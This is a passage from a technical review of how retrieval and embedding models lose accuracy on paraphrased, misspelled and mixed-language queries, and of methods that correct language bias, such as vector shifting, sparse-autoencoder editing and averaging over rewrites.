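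Newer models have a smaller advantage when the words themselves change. On MS MARCO, replacing one word with a synonym lowers the models' performance by 22 to 27%, while a paraphrase lowers it by 13 to 20%. *Lost in Decoding?* (2026) reports a similar loss from synonyms, about 16 to 22% for recent embedding models.

The generators may explain why replacing one word with a synonym appeared to do more harm than paraphrasing the whole query, which would be surprising if true. Judging by checks by Penha and colleagues, about half of the synonym replacements are invalid, and a wrong word such as "blackness" makes the loss look larger. Many of the invalid paraphrases are exact copies of the query, which cause no loss and make the average look smaller. The newer experiment filters out neither, so its ranking of the two changes is unreliable.

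The results support the prediction that short queries are the most fragile. Paraphrasing reduces performance by 13 to 20% on MS MARCO, where queries average 6 words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where they average 17.6. Losses on a third dataset, which averages 9.2 words per query, fall in between. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, but the pattern is much clearer here than among the STS datasets in PTEB.

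Larger Qwen3 models tend to be more robust in these tests, but not in PTEB. These tests include misspellings, which PTEB doesn't, and size may help most with such superficial edits, as it did in FLUKE.

Query style matters too. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compares embedding search with SPLADE, a neural method that still matches individual words, and with a combination of their rankings. The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

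| Style of query | Embedding search | SPLADE | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| Conversational | 69.0 | 70.4 | 76.3 |
| Semi-technical | 70.3 | 61.8 | 71.5 |
| Keywords | 80.4 | 73.2 | 80.8 |

Embedding search loses 9 points on conversational queries and SPLADE loses less than 2, but SPLADE loses more than embedding search on semi-technical queries. The combined ranking is best for every style, although it loses more than 11 points on semi-technical queries. In another test, on documents that combine text and images, *DocRetriever* (2026) reports that rephrasing queries lowers the scores of word-matching methods by about 8% and those of embedding search by about 4%. Which method loses more appears to depend on the kind of rewording.

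### Reworded questions to chatbots that search

In retrieval-augmented generation, a poor search result can lead to a wrong answer. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make questions more formal, vaguer or wordier, and added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words. They measured how often two embedding models and BM25 returned the right documents in their top results.

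A more formal tone did the least harm, but in HTEB a change of style lowered scores more than a paraphrase did. The amount of rewriting may explain the difference, since Perçin and colleagues' example, "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?", keeps the important words of the original question. Typing errors hurt the embedding models more than BM25, while adding unnecessary detail to a question hurt BM25 more, presumably because BM25 also matches the extra words.

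When Perçin and colleagues gave language models the correct documents directly, the models mostly answered correctly despite typing errors in the question, especially at the 10% level. Without any documents, the same errors reduced accuracy considerably, so finding the right documents matters more when the question contains mistakes.

Query variations written by people can lower accuracy more than automatic ones. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tests systems that determine when to search. With Contriever as the embedding model and Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, human variations lowered accuracy on questions that require combining several facts from 37.6% to 17.9%. Spelling errors lowered it to 23.0%, and grammatical errors only to 35.6%. Human variations lowered accuracy the most in three of four such comparisons with this language model.

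These losses include mistakes by the language model as well as failed searches, and Contriever is unusually sensitive to misspellings. People may also have changed the meaning of some questions, as the crowd workers did in 43% of cases. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether tests with one automatic change at a time capture the full effect of users' rewording. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) uses a language model to try to get closer to real users, rewriting the same query as people with different profiles might. A variant is valid only if it keeps the meaning and plausibly fits the profile.

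## Mixed-language queries and collections

People who speak two languages often mix them in one search query, and many organizations keep documents in more than one language. In the main test of mixed queries, English-centred models lose about 12 points and the highest-scoring multilingual model loses about 4. Mixed collections can reduce retrieval accuracy more. In one test on legal texts, a multilingual model finds the right passage for 88% of questions when question and passage share a language, but for only 41% when the question is in English and the passage is in Arabic. Accuracy drops mainly because irrelevant passages in the question's language rank above the right one.

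### Mixed queries and English documents

In CSR-L, the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues rewrote by hand, the queries mix languages while the documents stay in English. For example, one English query becomes "Should teachers get 终身教职?", where the Chinese words mean "tenure". The annotators mixed in whole phrases rather than single borrowed words and usually kept names and technical terms in English.

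The queries come from four datasets. Touché 2020 contains arguments on controversial questions, TREC-COVID contains medical papers, and HumanEval contains program code. FollowIR tests whether a model's ranking changes correctly when an instruction changes. The table shows drops in score, so negative values are increases.

| Method | Touché, Chinese | TREC-COVID, Chinese | HumanEval, Chinese | All four, Chinese | All four, Japanese |
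|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 22.6 | 9.2 | −6.8 | 6.56 | 8.12 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 25.4 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 12.36 | 12.51 |
| e5-large-v2 | 19.6 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 11.90 | 12.52 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 6.6 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 6.90 | 7.81 |
| bge-m3 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.38 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 10.4 | 7.8 | −0.2 | 4.74 | 6.03 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 3.68 | 3.86 |

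The averages understate the effect on ordinary search. FollowIR, which makes up a quarter of the average, uses its own metric, and most of these models score close to zero on it with or without mixing, so their scores can hardly fall. HumanEval has only 158 documents, and the annotators did not change the code in its queries. On Touché, by contrast, e5-large-v2 loses almost half of its original score.

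Touché and TREC-COVID have only about 50 queries each, so any single figure could be off by several points. One figure may also be a copying error, since e5-large-v2 has the same score on Touché, 22.88, with both Chinese and Japanese. But all nine embedding models in the test lose points on both datasets in both languages, which would not happen by chance.

Multilingual training clearly helps. In the closest comparison, e5-large-v2 loses 11.9 points on average, while its multilingual counterpart loses 6.9. Model size helps less, as the largest Qwen3 model loses only about one point less than the smallest with Chinese and two points less with Japanese.

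BM25 shows roughly what happens when a method ignores the foreign words, because it can't match Chinese words to English documents and ranks by the remaining English. Its score on Touché falls by 38%, compared with 46% for e5-large-v2 and 52% for all-MiniLM-L12-v2. The two English-centred models apparently get nothing useful from the Chinese phrase, which may even distort how they represent the rest of the query.

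On HumanEval, BM25 does better with mixed Chinese-English queries than with English ones. HumanEval queries are long and contain examples of inputs and outputs, which may affect BM25's scores more when the query has fewer ordinary English words. ColBERT v2, which compares texts token by token, also gains 2 points on the Chinese version, and the reranker bge-reranker-v2-m3 gains 6. But all three do worse on the Japanese version, so the gains probably depend on how the annotators happened to word the Chinese queries.

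Zeng and colleagues tried reranking, using Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to retrieve 100 candidates and a Qwen3 reranker of the same size to reorder them. This cut the loss by about half, from 10.4 to 5.4 points on Touché and from 7.8 to 3.3 on TREC-COVID. They also tested a newer collection of legal cases, which developers are less likely to have tuned their models on. Multilingual-e5-large lost 18.1 points there and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B lost 2.9.

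Weak knowledge of Chinese cannot be the only cause. Three multilingual models also lost between 4.6 and 7.9 points on Chinese documents when a language model mixed English into the Chinese queries, although English is the language with the most training data. Zeng and colleagues did not test queries translated completely into Chinese against the same English documents, so CSR-L doesn't show whether a mixed query is harder for a model than a fully translated one.

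### The shift in the embeddings

Zeng and colleagues reduced the query vectors of two models to three dimensions and plotted them. English and mixed queries form two separate clusters for e5-large-v2 but overlap much more for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On Touché, the distance between the centres of the two groups is 0.25 for e5-large-v2 and 0.20 for the Qwen3 model, but these numbers are hard to compare because models differ in how widely they spread their vectors.

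Separate clusters don't by themselves explain the losses. Suppose that mixing in Chinese moves every query vector q by the same amount d. The score of a document x then becomes

(q + d) · x = q · x + d · x

Scaling q + d back to length 1 doesn't change the order of the documents. For a given document x, the added term d · x is the same for every query. If all documents are in English and have similar values of d · x, their scores change by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The losses in CSR-L must then come from movement that varies from query to query, such as losing the idea of tenure, or from differences in d · x among the English documents.

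If the collection also held Chinese documents and d pointed towards them, the same shift would raise every Chinese document in the ranking, relevant or not.

### CS-MTEB and the figure of 27%

CS-MTEB extends the test to 11 datasets and seven types of task. A language model, MiMo-V2-Flash, rewrote the text to mix English with each of nine other languages. Two raters gave 50 of the rewritten queries 9.8 out of 10 for keeping the information and 9.2 for naturalness.

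The largest loss Zeng and colleagues report is 27%, for e5-large-v2 with Chinese, where the average score falls from 55.91 to 40.70. The average weights each type of task equally, so the single reranking dataset, AskUbuntu, counts as much as the five retrieval datasets together. The last column of the table leaves reranking out.

| Embedding model | English | Mixed with Chinese | Relative loss | Relative loss without reranking |
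|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 55.91 | 40.70 | 27% | 21% |
| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | 54.62 | 45.33 | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 64.12 | 57.24 | 11% | 6% |

AskUbuntu accounts for more than half of the Qwen3 model's loss. In this dataset, a model must pick the duplicates of a technical question from a list of candidates. With Chinese mixed into the question, the Qwen3 model falls from 63.1 to 37.1, Arctic from 62.4 to 34.3 and e5-large-v2 from 60.2 to about 22. The drop is about as large with Spanish, and apparently with all nine languages, although the paper's columns for five of them seem to be in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues conclude that ranking tasks are especially fragile.

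There is good reason to doubt this result, because mixing a phrase into a question should not do several times as much harm as translating all of it. In HTEB, Frank and Afli translate the whole AskUbuntu question and leave the candidates in English, yet several multilingual models lose only one to two points overall on that task. Translation makes up a third of the overall score, so even if it caused the entire loss, it would lower scores by only three to six points, unless other transformations raised them.

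The mixed-language scores are also implausibly low. AskUbuntu normally has 20 candidates per question, of which five or six on average are duplicates, so random ordering would score a little under 40. A model that can't interpret the question should score about the same, but e5-large-v2 scores between 22 and 27. The Qwen3 model also scores slightly below chance, although the same kind of mixing only lowers its score on sentence pairs from 91.1 to 86.7.

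The edited dataset may have lost its candidate lists, which would have forced the models to search all its questions instead of ranking 20 candidates. The metric, mean average precision over the first 1,000 results, can be computed either way. The comparison with HTEB is not decisive, because HTEB's Qwen3 model is larger and the two benchmarks may differ in candidates or cutoff. Scoring the original English questions on the edited dataset would show whether language caused the drop, because it could not be the cause if they also scored around 37.

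When reranking is left out, e5-large-v2 loses more points with languages distant from English. It loses 11.4 with Chinese and 9.1 with Japanese, compared with 8.7 with German and 7.1 with Spanish. This fits the prediction that distant languages reduce an English-centred model's scores more, although Zeng and colleagues write that the model loses similar amounts with close and distant languages. On the same tasks, the Qwen3 model loses between 3.2 and 4.0 points with all four languages.

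Outside reranking, the largest loss is on sentence pairs, where e5-large-v2 falls by 25 points when MiMo mixes Chinese into only one of the two sentences. Clustering is the only task where multilingual training doesn't seem to reduce the loss. All three models lose between 6.0 and 6.5 points with Chinese, even though the rewriting affects only 10% of the document text. A small amount of Chinese may make the embeddings of texts more similar regardless of topic, but nobody has tested this.

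### What vocabulary expansion recovers

English-centred models have few tokens for Chinese or Japanese words, so their tokenizers break these words into rare fragments. To find out how much of the loss comes from this, Zeng and colleagues added common words of the other language to the vocabulary as new tokens. They set each new token's input vector, which represents the token before the model takes context into account, to the average of the input vectors of the word's English translations in a bilingual dictionary. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

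The table shows averages over the four CSR-L datasets.

| Model and language | English queries | Mixed queries | Mixed, after expansion | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, Chinese | 42.5 | 30.1 | 37.7 | 62% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, Japanese | 42.5 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35% |
| e5-large-v2, Chinese | 47.2 | 35.3 | 43.5 | 69% |
| e5-large-v2, Japanese | 47.2 | 34.7 | 39.8 | 41% |

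Zeng and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap and conclude that mixed queries are more than a vocabulary problem, but vocabulary seems to be most of the problem for English-centred models and Chinese. On Touché and TREC-COVID, where e5-large-v2 lost the most, expansion recovers 80 to 85% of the loss, even though it amounts to a crude word-by-word translation inside the model. Expansion recovers less with Japanese, perhaps because a word list covers inflected Japanese words less well.

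Multilingual models provide stronger evidence of a deeper problem. Most of them still lose 4 to 7 points on CSR-L, even though they have tokens for Chinese and were trained on a great deal of it.

### When documents in several languages compete

CSR-L and HTEB change the language of the query but keep all documents in one language. In a collection with several languages, a model also has to rank documents in different languages against each other. Many models rank documents in the query's language above equally or more relevant ones in other languages (same-language preference).

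Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, built a test that reveals this preference. They took two sets of documents, one of 390 laws and one of travel information, from United Arab Emirates government websites that publish every page in both English and Arabic. They kept one randomly chosen version of each document, so neither language holds better or more relevant information. A language model then wrote about 3,600 questions, each in a randomly chosen language and answerable from a single document.

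The table shows how often at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer.

| Question | Passage with the answer | BGE-M3, laws | Multilingual-E5, laws | BGE-M3, travel | Multilingual-E5, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% | 91% | 55% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% | 79% | 64% |

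Two different failures could produce the low figures. The model might represent an English question too poorly to match it with the answer in Arabic. Or it might rank the answer above other Arabic passages but score English passages higher just because they are in English.

Suppose an English question has a similarity of 0.62 to the Arabic passage that answers it and at most 0.55 to every other Arabic passage. A search of only the Arabic passages ranks the answer first. Suppose the collection also contains 30 English passages that are on the same subject but don't answer the question, and each has a similarity of 0.65 because sharing the question's language adds 0.1. The answer then drops to 31st place, and a system that uses only the top 20 passages misses it.

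To tell the two failures apart, Amiraz and colleagues repeated the search using only documents in the language of the right answer. The differences between language combinations nearly disappeared. Both models can therefore match an English question to an Arabic passage, but they don't score passages in different languages on a common scale. Restricting the search also halves the number of competing passages, but it does this for every language combination, so it can't explain why the differences shrank. The test could miss a milder problem with matching questions to passages across languages, because it counts a right passage in 15th place as much as one in first.

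This fits the prediction from training theory that a language bias shows up mainly when candidates in several languages compete.

BGE-M3 finds English answers to Arabic questions almost as often as Arabic ones, but it often misses Arabic answers to English questions. Two biases together would explain this, one toward the question's language and one toward English. These roughly cancel out when the question is in Arabic and add up when it is in English. Multilingual-E5 does much worse whenever the question and answer are in different languages, whichever of the two is in English, so its bias toward the question's language must be stronger than its bias toward English.

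The simplest remedy supports the same diagnosis. Amiraz and colleagues took the ten best passages from each language instead of the 20 best overall, so English and Arabic passages no longer competed. The share of questions with an answer among the 20 passages rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 for multilingual-E5, with no significant loss when question and answer shared a language. This method works well for two equally common languages. With ten languages, each would get only two places, and a language with few relevant documents would still get both of its places.

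The preference also affects chatbot answers that rely on the search. Using multilingual-E5 to search the laws, the chatbot answered 68% of questions correctly when the question and passage were in the same language and 30% when they were in different languages.

### Measuring the preference

Amiraz and colleagues compare success rates, which requires knowing where the answer is. Without needing to know this, Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, measured how often a retrieved document is in the query's language and compared this with the share expected if language made no difference. One of their collections has 7,433 web passages spread evenly over 14 languages, so the expected share there is about 7%.

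Nomic's multilingual embedding model distributes its results almost evenly across languages. Multilingual-E5 is biased toward the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, which retrieves little in other languages because it relies on shared words. Multilingual-E5 still places the right passage among the first 100 for 77.5% of queries in this collection, compared with 88.6% for Nomic's model, so a good average score can apparently hide a strong language bias.

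When all the documents are in English, the success rate of multilingual-E5 rises from 77.5% to 94.7%, while that of Nomic's model rises by less than 4 points. Part of the gain may come from better text, because the English passages are the originals and the others are machine translations.

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, however, translation lowers multilingual-E5's success rate from 48.3% to 19.5%, but raises that of Nomic's model by 2 points. The cause is unclear, since bad translations should have hurt both models. Goworek and colleagues call the effect of translation limited, which fits the result for Nomic's model but not changes of 17 and 29 points in opposite directions.

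Training XLM-R, a general language model, on up to 1,000 translated sentences per language pair raised its success rate on the web passages from 1.6% to 68.0% and made its choice of languages much more even. Its initial success rate was barely above the 1.3% expected from random selection, so its strong initial preference shows only that a model not yet trained for the task groups texts by language. Nomic's model, which had already been trained for the task, gained nothing from the same sentences.

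Counting the languages of retrieved documents can be misleading in most real collections, because some languages have more or better documents on a subject. A model that returns mostly English articles about American football, for example, may be right to do so. These passages avoid the problem because they are evenly distributed across languages.

### Rerankers

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, found that widely used rerankers have similar language preferences to embedding models, although a good reranker could in principle correct an embedding model's bias. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 passages per question from Wikipedia in 13 languages, and a reranker picked the best five. With BGE's reranker, English and the question's language together filled well over half of the five places.

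Favoring English passages could be sensible, since English Wikipedia is by far the largest edition. To test this, Wang and colleagues split the 50 passages by language, reranked each group separately, had a language model answer the question from each group's top five, and kept the best answer. The average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 with Llama as the language model and from 46.7 to 61.3 with Qwen2.5. The best answers came from many languages, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that the rerankers suppress good evidence.

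The method exaggerates the effect of language. It grades up to 13 answers against the correct one and keeps the best, which would raise the score even if all the groups were equally useful and the language model's answers merely varied. When several languages tie for the best answer, they share the credit equally, so easy questions make the evidence look evenly spread across languages.

Their main example doesn't show a language preference either. When asked in English who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the reranker missed a German passage with the answer, which was in tenth place. But the five passages above the cutoff were all in different languages (Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese).

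Retraining gives a better idea of how much the preference harms answers. The team's method, LAURA, trains a reranker on passages that actually helped language models answer correctly, after giving each language an equal chance to contribute. For BGE's reranker, this more than halved the distance between the languages it picked and the languages of the best answers, but the answers improved by only 1.0 point. Uneven choice of languages therefore probably accounts for a small part of the 15-point gap, although a reranker can still pick the wrong passages in the right languages.

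Wang and colleagues also report a fairness measure called PEER, which compares the ranks of relevant documents in different languages. For each query, a statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if language had no effect on rank. PEER is the average of these p-values, and a higher score is meant to indicate fairer ranking. LAURA raised PEER from 0.59 to 0.66 for BGE's reranker.

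If language had no effect, the p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, so a score of 0.59 is not evidence of bias. With only about seven relevant documents per query, the test can rarely detect a preference. The direct comparison of success rates by Amiraz and colleagues is far more convincing.

### Which document a language model cites

Even when a system retrieves the right documents in both languages, the language model that writes the answer may favour one language. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight language models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, which contradicted each other on one fact. On average, the models followed the article in the other language 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that language than when it was in English.

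When only one article contained the fact, the larger commercial models usually found that article, whatever the language of the question. They can evidently match questions to articles in both languages, so this problem too seems to come from how they rank one language against the other rather than from a failure to capture the meaning of either.

Texts in the same language tend to have more similar embeddings, which might explain why language models prefer to cite articles in the question's language. Ki and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 billion parameters. They measured how much more similar each question was to the article in its own language than to the other article, and checked whether the models were more likely to cite the same-language article when this difference was larger. The 30 correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.27. Most were positive, but only five were significantly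 positive. Embedding similarity therefore didn't reliably predict which article a model cited.

This is compatible with the findings on search. The embeddings came from inside the language models that wrote the answers, not from models trained for retrieval, and the models had already been given both articles. An embedding search, by contrast, ranks documents by similarity by definition.

The test also can't detect a constant advantage. If sharing a language added 0.1 to the similarity for every question, that 0.1 could influence every answer without producing any correlation, because it would never vary. The result does suggest that the language preference in writing answers has causes of its own. A system that retrieves evenly from English and Arabic could still base its answer on whichever document matches the user's language.

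## Interventions that try to restore the lost performance

Comparisons between models rarely show why one is more robust, because models differ in size, data and design at once. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, for example, models built on large language models handle misspelled queries better than older models. Their training on noisy web text may be the reason, but the comparison doesn't establish it. An intervention gives stronger evidence, because if removing one component from a model's vectors restores the lost performance, that component was part of the cause.

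For mixed-language search, researchers have used interventions to identify such an ingredient in at least one widely used model. Repairs for paraphrase bring smaller gains to strong models, and researchers have mostly measured those gains on the original benchmark texts rather than reworded ones.

### Removing language units from the vectors

An embedding contains information about a text's language as well as its meaning. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether this language information causes same-language preference. They left the model multilingual-e5-large unchanged and edited its vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a vector into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Each position in the list is called a unit, which is active if its number is above zero.

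1. The network learns an encoder E and a decoder D. For an embedding e, it computes z = topₖ(ReLU(E(e))), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and topₖ keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes ‖e − D(z)‖². Here e has 1,024 entries, z has 262,144 and k is 4,096.
2. For each unit i and language ℓ, Kim and colleagues calculate p(i, ℓ), the share of texts in that language that activate the unit. They select units for which this share is at least 99.9%.
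3. They set the selected units to zero, which gives z′, and use D(z′), scaled to length 1, in place of e. They do this for queries and documents alike.

The test collections come from two sets of passages with translations, Belebele in ten languages and XQuAD in six. Every translation of the right passage counts as relevant, so a model that returns passages only in the question's language misses most of the relevant passages. The table shows nDCG@20, which is nDCG@10 extended to 20 results. The averages include all languages in each collection.

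| Language of the question | Belebele, before | Belebele, after | XQuAD, before | XQuAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 34.0 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 85.0 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 83.6 |
| Hindi | 38.4 | 44.8 | 70.2 | 84.4 |
| Russian | 27.4 | 27.7 | 79.7 | 89.6 |
| English | 73.2 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 65.3 | 71.4 | 86.1 |

Rebuilding the vectors without removing any units gives averages of 54.1 and 72.0, so nearly all of the gain comes from the removal. For Chinese questions on Belebele, the first 20 results before the edit contain an average of 17.0 irrelevant Chinese passages and only 2.6 of the ten relevant passages. After the edit, they contain 5.3 irrelevant Chinese passages and 6.8 of the relevant ones. Some preference for Chinese remains, because Chinese passages make up 40% of the irrelevant results but only 10% of the collection.

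Russian questions hardly gain on Belebele, but a flaw in the test may be the reason. jina-embeddings-v3 also scores very low on these questions (20.7), yet both it and multilingual-e5-large do well on Russian questions in XQuAD. A mistake in matching Belebele's Russian questions to their passages would explain this better than a weakness that both models show on only one of the collections.

It is less clear that the removed units represent only language identity. Removing just the units that are active in nearly all texts of a single language lowers the Belebele average from 53.6 to 51.8. The average improves only when Kim and colleagues also remove units that are this active in two or more languages. They suggest that these shared units reflect scripts or the way the tokenizer splits words, which is plausible, but they did not test removing the shared units alone or an equal number of other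 very active units. As a partial control, they removed the dominant directions of the whole embedding space, regardless of language, and the average barely changed (53.9).

The result is also very sensitive to the threshold. At 99.8% the Belebele average is 60.2 instead of 65.3, at 99.7% it is 48.2, and at 99.5% it is 8.7, which is too low for the search to be useful. The main results use the threshold that worked best on these collections, so the gain on new material may be closer to the 6 or 7 points that neighbouring thresholds give.

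For jina-embeddings-v3, a separately trained autoencoder raises the average only from 54.0 to 54.3 on Belebele and from 74.1 to 75.6 on XQuAD, and most of the XQuAD gain comes from rebuilding the embeddings alone. Either this model has much less language bias to remove or the method doesn't find it.

Editing a stored vector takes about a twentieth as long as embedding the text again and can be done without the text, but it requires knowing the language of every query and document.

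### Subtracting one vector per language

A much simpler edit does at least as well. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, assume that a language moves all of its texts by roughly the same amount in the same direction. They estimate this movement from 533,000 English passages and their machine translations. For language ℓ it is the average difference

V_ℓ = average of [ f(translation into ℓ) − f(English original) ]

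where f is the embedding model. For English queries, they replace each document vector x in language ℓ with x − αV_ℓ and leave the queries alone. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If the queries are in Chinese, they estimate the differences from Chinese instead.

For English queries, subtracting a fixed vector from the embeddings raises the average nDCG@20 of multilingual-e5-large over four collections from 63.3 to 73.7. For Chinese questions on Belebele, the model's score rises from 32.1 to 82.5. The sparse autoencoder raised that score from a similar starting point to 69.5, although the two experiments use different numbers of languages. Subtracting a fixed vector adds no knowledge of Chinese or Arabic to the model, so the embeddings must already have contained the information needed to match these texts, but a constant shift kept it from showing up in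 the cosine similarity.

The older method of centering, which Libovický and colleagues proposed in 2020, subtracts each language's mean vector μ_ℓ from all texts in that language, including the queries. It is closely related to SHIFT. If both methods use the same translated passages, the average difference is the difference between the averages, so V_ℓ = μ_ℓ − μ_en. At α = 1 the two methods then give these vectors:

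| Method | Document in language ℓ | English query |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | x − μ_ℓ | q − μ_en |
| SHIFT | x − μ_ℓ + μ_en | q |

The difference between the document and the query is the same in both rows. Centering also subtracts the English mean from every vector, which changes the cosines. The next table shows how this affects the average nDCG@20 on the four collections. Direction removal, another older method, deletes the strongest direction in each language's vectors.

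| Embedding model | Unedited | Centering | Direction removal | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embeddinggemma-300m | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 63.3 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| bge-m3 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |

Centering alone recovers most of the performance that SHIFT recovers for multilingual-e5-large. It slightly reduces performance for bge-m3, perhaps because the common mean contains useful information. Three other models gain between 0.4 and 1.5 points from SHIFT.

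Among the six models, only multilingual-e5-large therefore seems to have a large constant shift, at least with English queries. The other models gained little, but they may still have language bias. BGE-M3 often missed Arabic answers to English questions about Emirati laws, where many passages cover similar subjects. Passages in Belebele are easier to tell apart, so a small shift may do less damage there, though nobody has applied SHIFT to the laws to check.

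Jang and colleagues also tested a collection not made of translations, with English queries and Chinese and Russian documents. The average gain over the six models was only 1.1 points. Multilingual-e5-large gained 3.9, and bge-m3 lost 0.2. Correcting the language balance helps more in collections of translations than it would in most real collections, because every question in them has relevant passages in all or several languages.

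Another experiment supports the idea that the fault is a shift. When the queries came in many languages at once, Jang and colleagues moved all document embeddings towards English. This raised the average score for multilingual-e5-large from 52.1 to 69.5 without moving the queries. Moving the queries as well added only 0.1. This is expected from the geometry, because once the documents of every language have the same average position, shifting a query changes its similarity with each language by about the same amount, so no language gains an advantage.

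The best strength α for multilingual-e5-large is 0.6. Pushing one language further moves its documents up the ranking and relevant documents in other languages down. Jang and colleagues chose the best α for each model on the test collections, but every value they tried beat the unedited model on average.

Mistaken language labels do only moderate harm. Multilingual-e5-large averaged 60.0 over five collections with labels from an automatic language detector, compared with 61.3 with correct labels and 49.9 without the edit. In the collection of Chinese and Russian documents, the detector was right only half the time, but the edit still raised the score by 1.2 points.

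### Training queries to agree across languages

In *Language Bias in Information Retrieval*, Yang, Jiang and Baldwin (2025) changed the training instead of the finished vectors. They trained two older multilingual language models, mBERT and XLM-R, to search European Parliament speeches. The queries are debate titles, which exist in all 24 official languages.

Their method, LaKDA, adds a term to the usual contrastive loss. For a query and its translation, it converts the similarities to the same set of documents into two probability distributions, p_a and p_b, and penalizes the difference between them:

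LaKDA loss = Σⱼ p_b(j) log [ p_b(j) / p_a(j) ]

The sum runs over the documents j. A shift that affects all candidates equally does not change this kind of score-matching loss. But the candidates here are in many languages, so if German speeches score higher for a German query and French speeches score higher for its French version, the distributions differ and the loss rises.

Yang and colleagues compared this with a more obvious remedy, a penalty on the squared distance between the vectors of a query and its translation. The table shows mean reciprocal rank, which scores each query 100 if its first relevant document ranks first, 50 if second, and so on. Agreement is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the top five results for different language versions of the same query.

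| Model and added loss | Reciprocal rank | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, none | 35.6 | 13.1 |
| mBERT, squared distance | 24.0 | 13.8 |
| mBERT, LaKDA | 40.0 | 16.5 |
| XLM-R, none | 46.5 | 11.7 |
| XLM-R, squared distance | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| XLM-R, LaKDA | 61.0 | 15.9 |

Training mBERT to pull translated queries together reduced its search performance by a third and hardly improved agreement, possibly because training can reduce the distance between translations by drawing all queries closer together, including unrelated ones. Distillation with a squared distance avoids this because the teacher's vectors are fixed. The mBERT result illustrates why low embedding drift is a poor goal by itself.

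LaKDA improved both measures, but agreement stayed low. It also requires retraining the model and re-embedding the whole collection, and Yang and colleagues did not try it on a current embedding model. XLM-R with LaKDA scored 21.2 on Maltese when trained without Maltese queries, 34.9 when trained with the official translations, and 36.2 when trained with machine translations.

### What averaging over rewrites can remove

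Paraphrase has no label that corresponds to a language, so there is no obvious vector to subtract. An alternative is to have a language model write several versions of each text and average their embeddings. Suppose the ideal vector for a meaning is m, and the embedding of rewrite i is

eᵢ = m + b + εᵢ

where b is a shift common to all rewrites and εᵢ is a random deviation that differs between them. If the deviations are independent and average to zero, with an expected squared length of σ², the mean of n rewrites has an expected squared distance from m of

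‖b‖² + σ²/n

Averaging divides the random part of the error by n and leaves the common part unchanged. With σ² = 0.10 and ‖b‖² = 0.05, the error falls quickly and then levels off.

| Rewrites averaged | Random part | Common part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 64 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

If the language model makes every version more formal, for example, the versions have a common shift that averaging does not remove. Averaging twenty German translations of an English sentence would likewise leave the shift that comes from German. If the rewrites resemble one another, they also share some of their random deviations, so the random part falls more slowly than the formula implies.

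Thirukovalluru and Dhingra (2024) give a similar argument for averaging in *GenEOL* and test it on language models not trained for embeddings. With Mistral 7B, the average STS score rises from 72.9 for the original sentences alone to 79.1 with eight rewrites and 80.0 with 32. The gains level off at around 16 rewrites, which the researchers attribute to repetition. Variety helps, as the calculation suggests, since eight rewrites of a single kind give between 74.3 and 78.1, while eight spread across four kinds give 78.6.

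Their most informative result comes from splitting the rewrites unevenly between the two sentences in a pair. Sixteen rewrites of each sentence give a score of 79.7, but 32 of one and none of the other give 69 to 70, which is worse than no rewriting. A shift common to all rewrites can explain this. If both sentences' vectors move by b, the difference between them stays the same, but moving only one adds b to the difference. Random deviations can't explain the drop, because averaging the rewrites of even one sentence should reduce them. Thirukovalluru and Dhingra offer a related explanation, that the averaged sentence keeps only its core meaning while the other keeps its details.

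The starting scores in that work are low because the models were not trained for embeddings. *GASE* (Frank and Afli, 2024) tried averaging on 12 models, most of which were trained for embeddings, and the better ones gained little. The table shows average scores on ten English STS datasets. Each language model contributed one paraphrase.

| Embedding model | Original only | With 1 paraphrase | With 3 paraphrases |
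|---|---|---|---|
| bert-large-cased | 60.8 | 66.3 | 68.4 |
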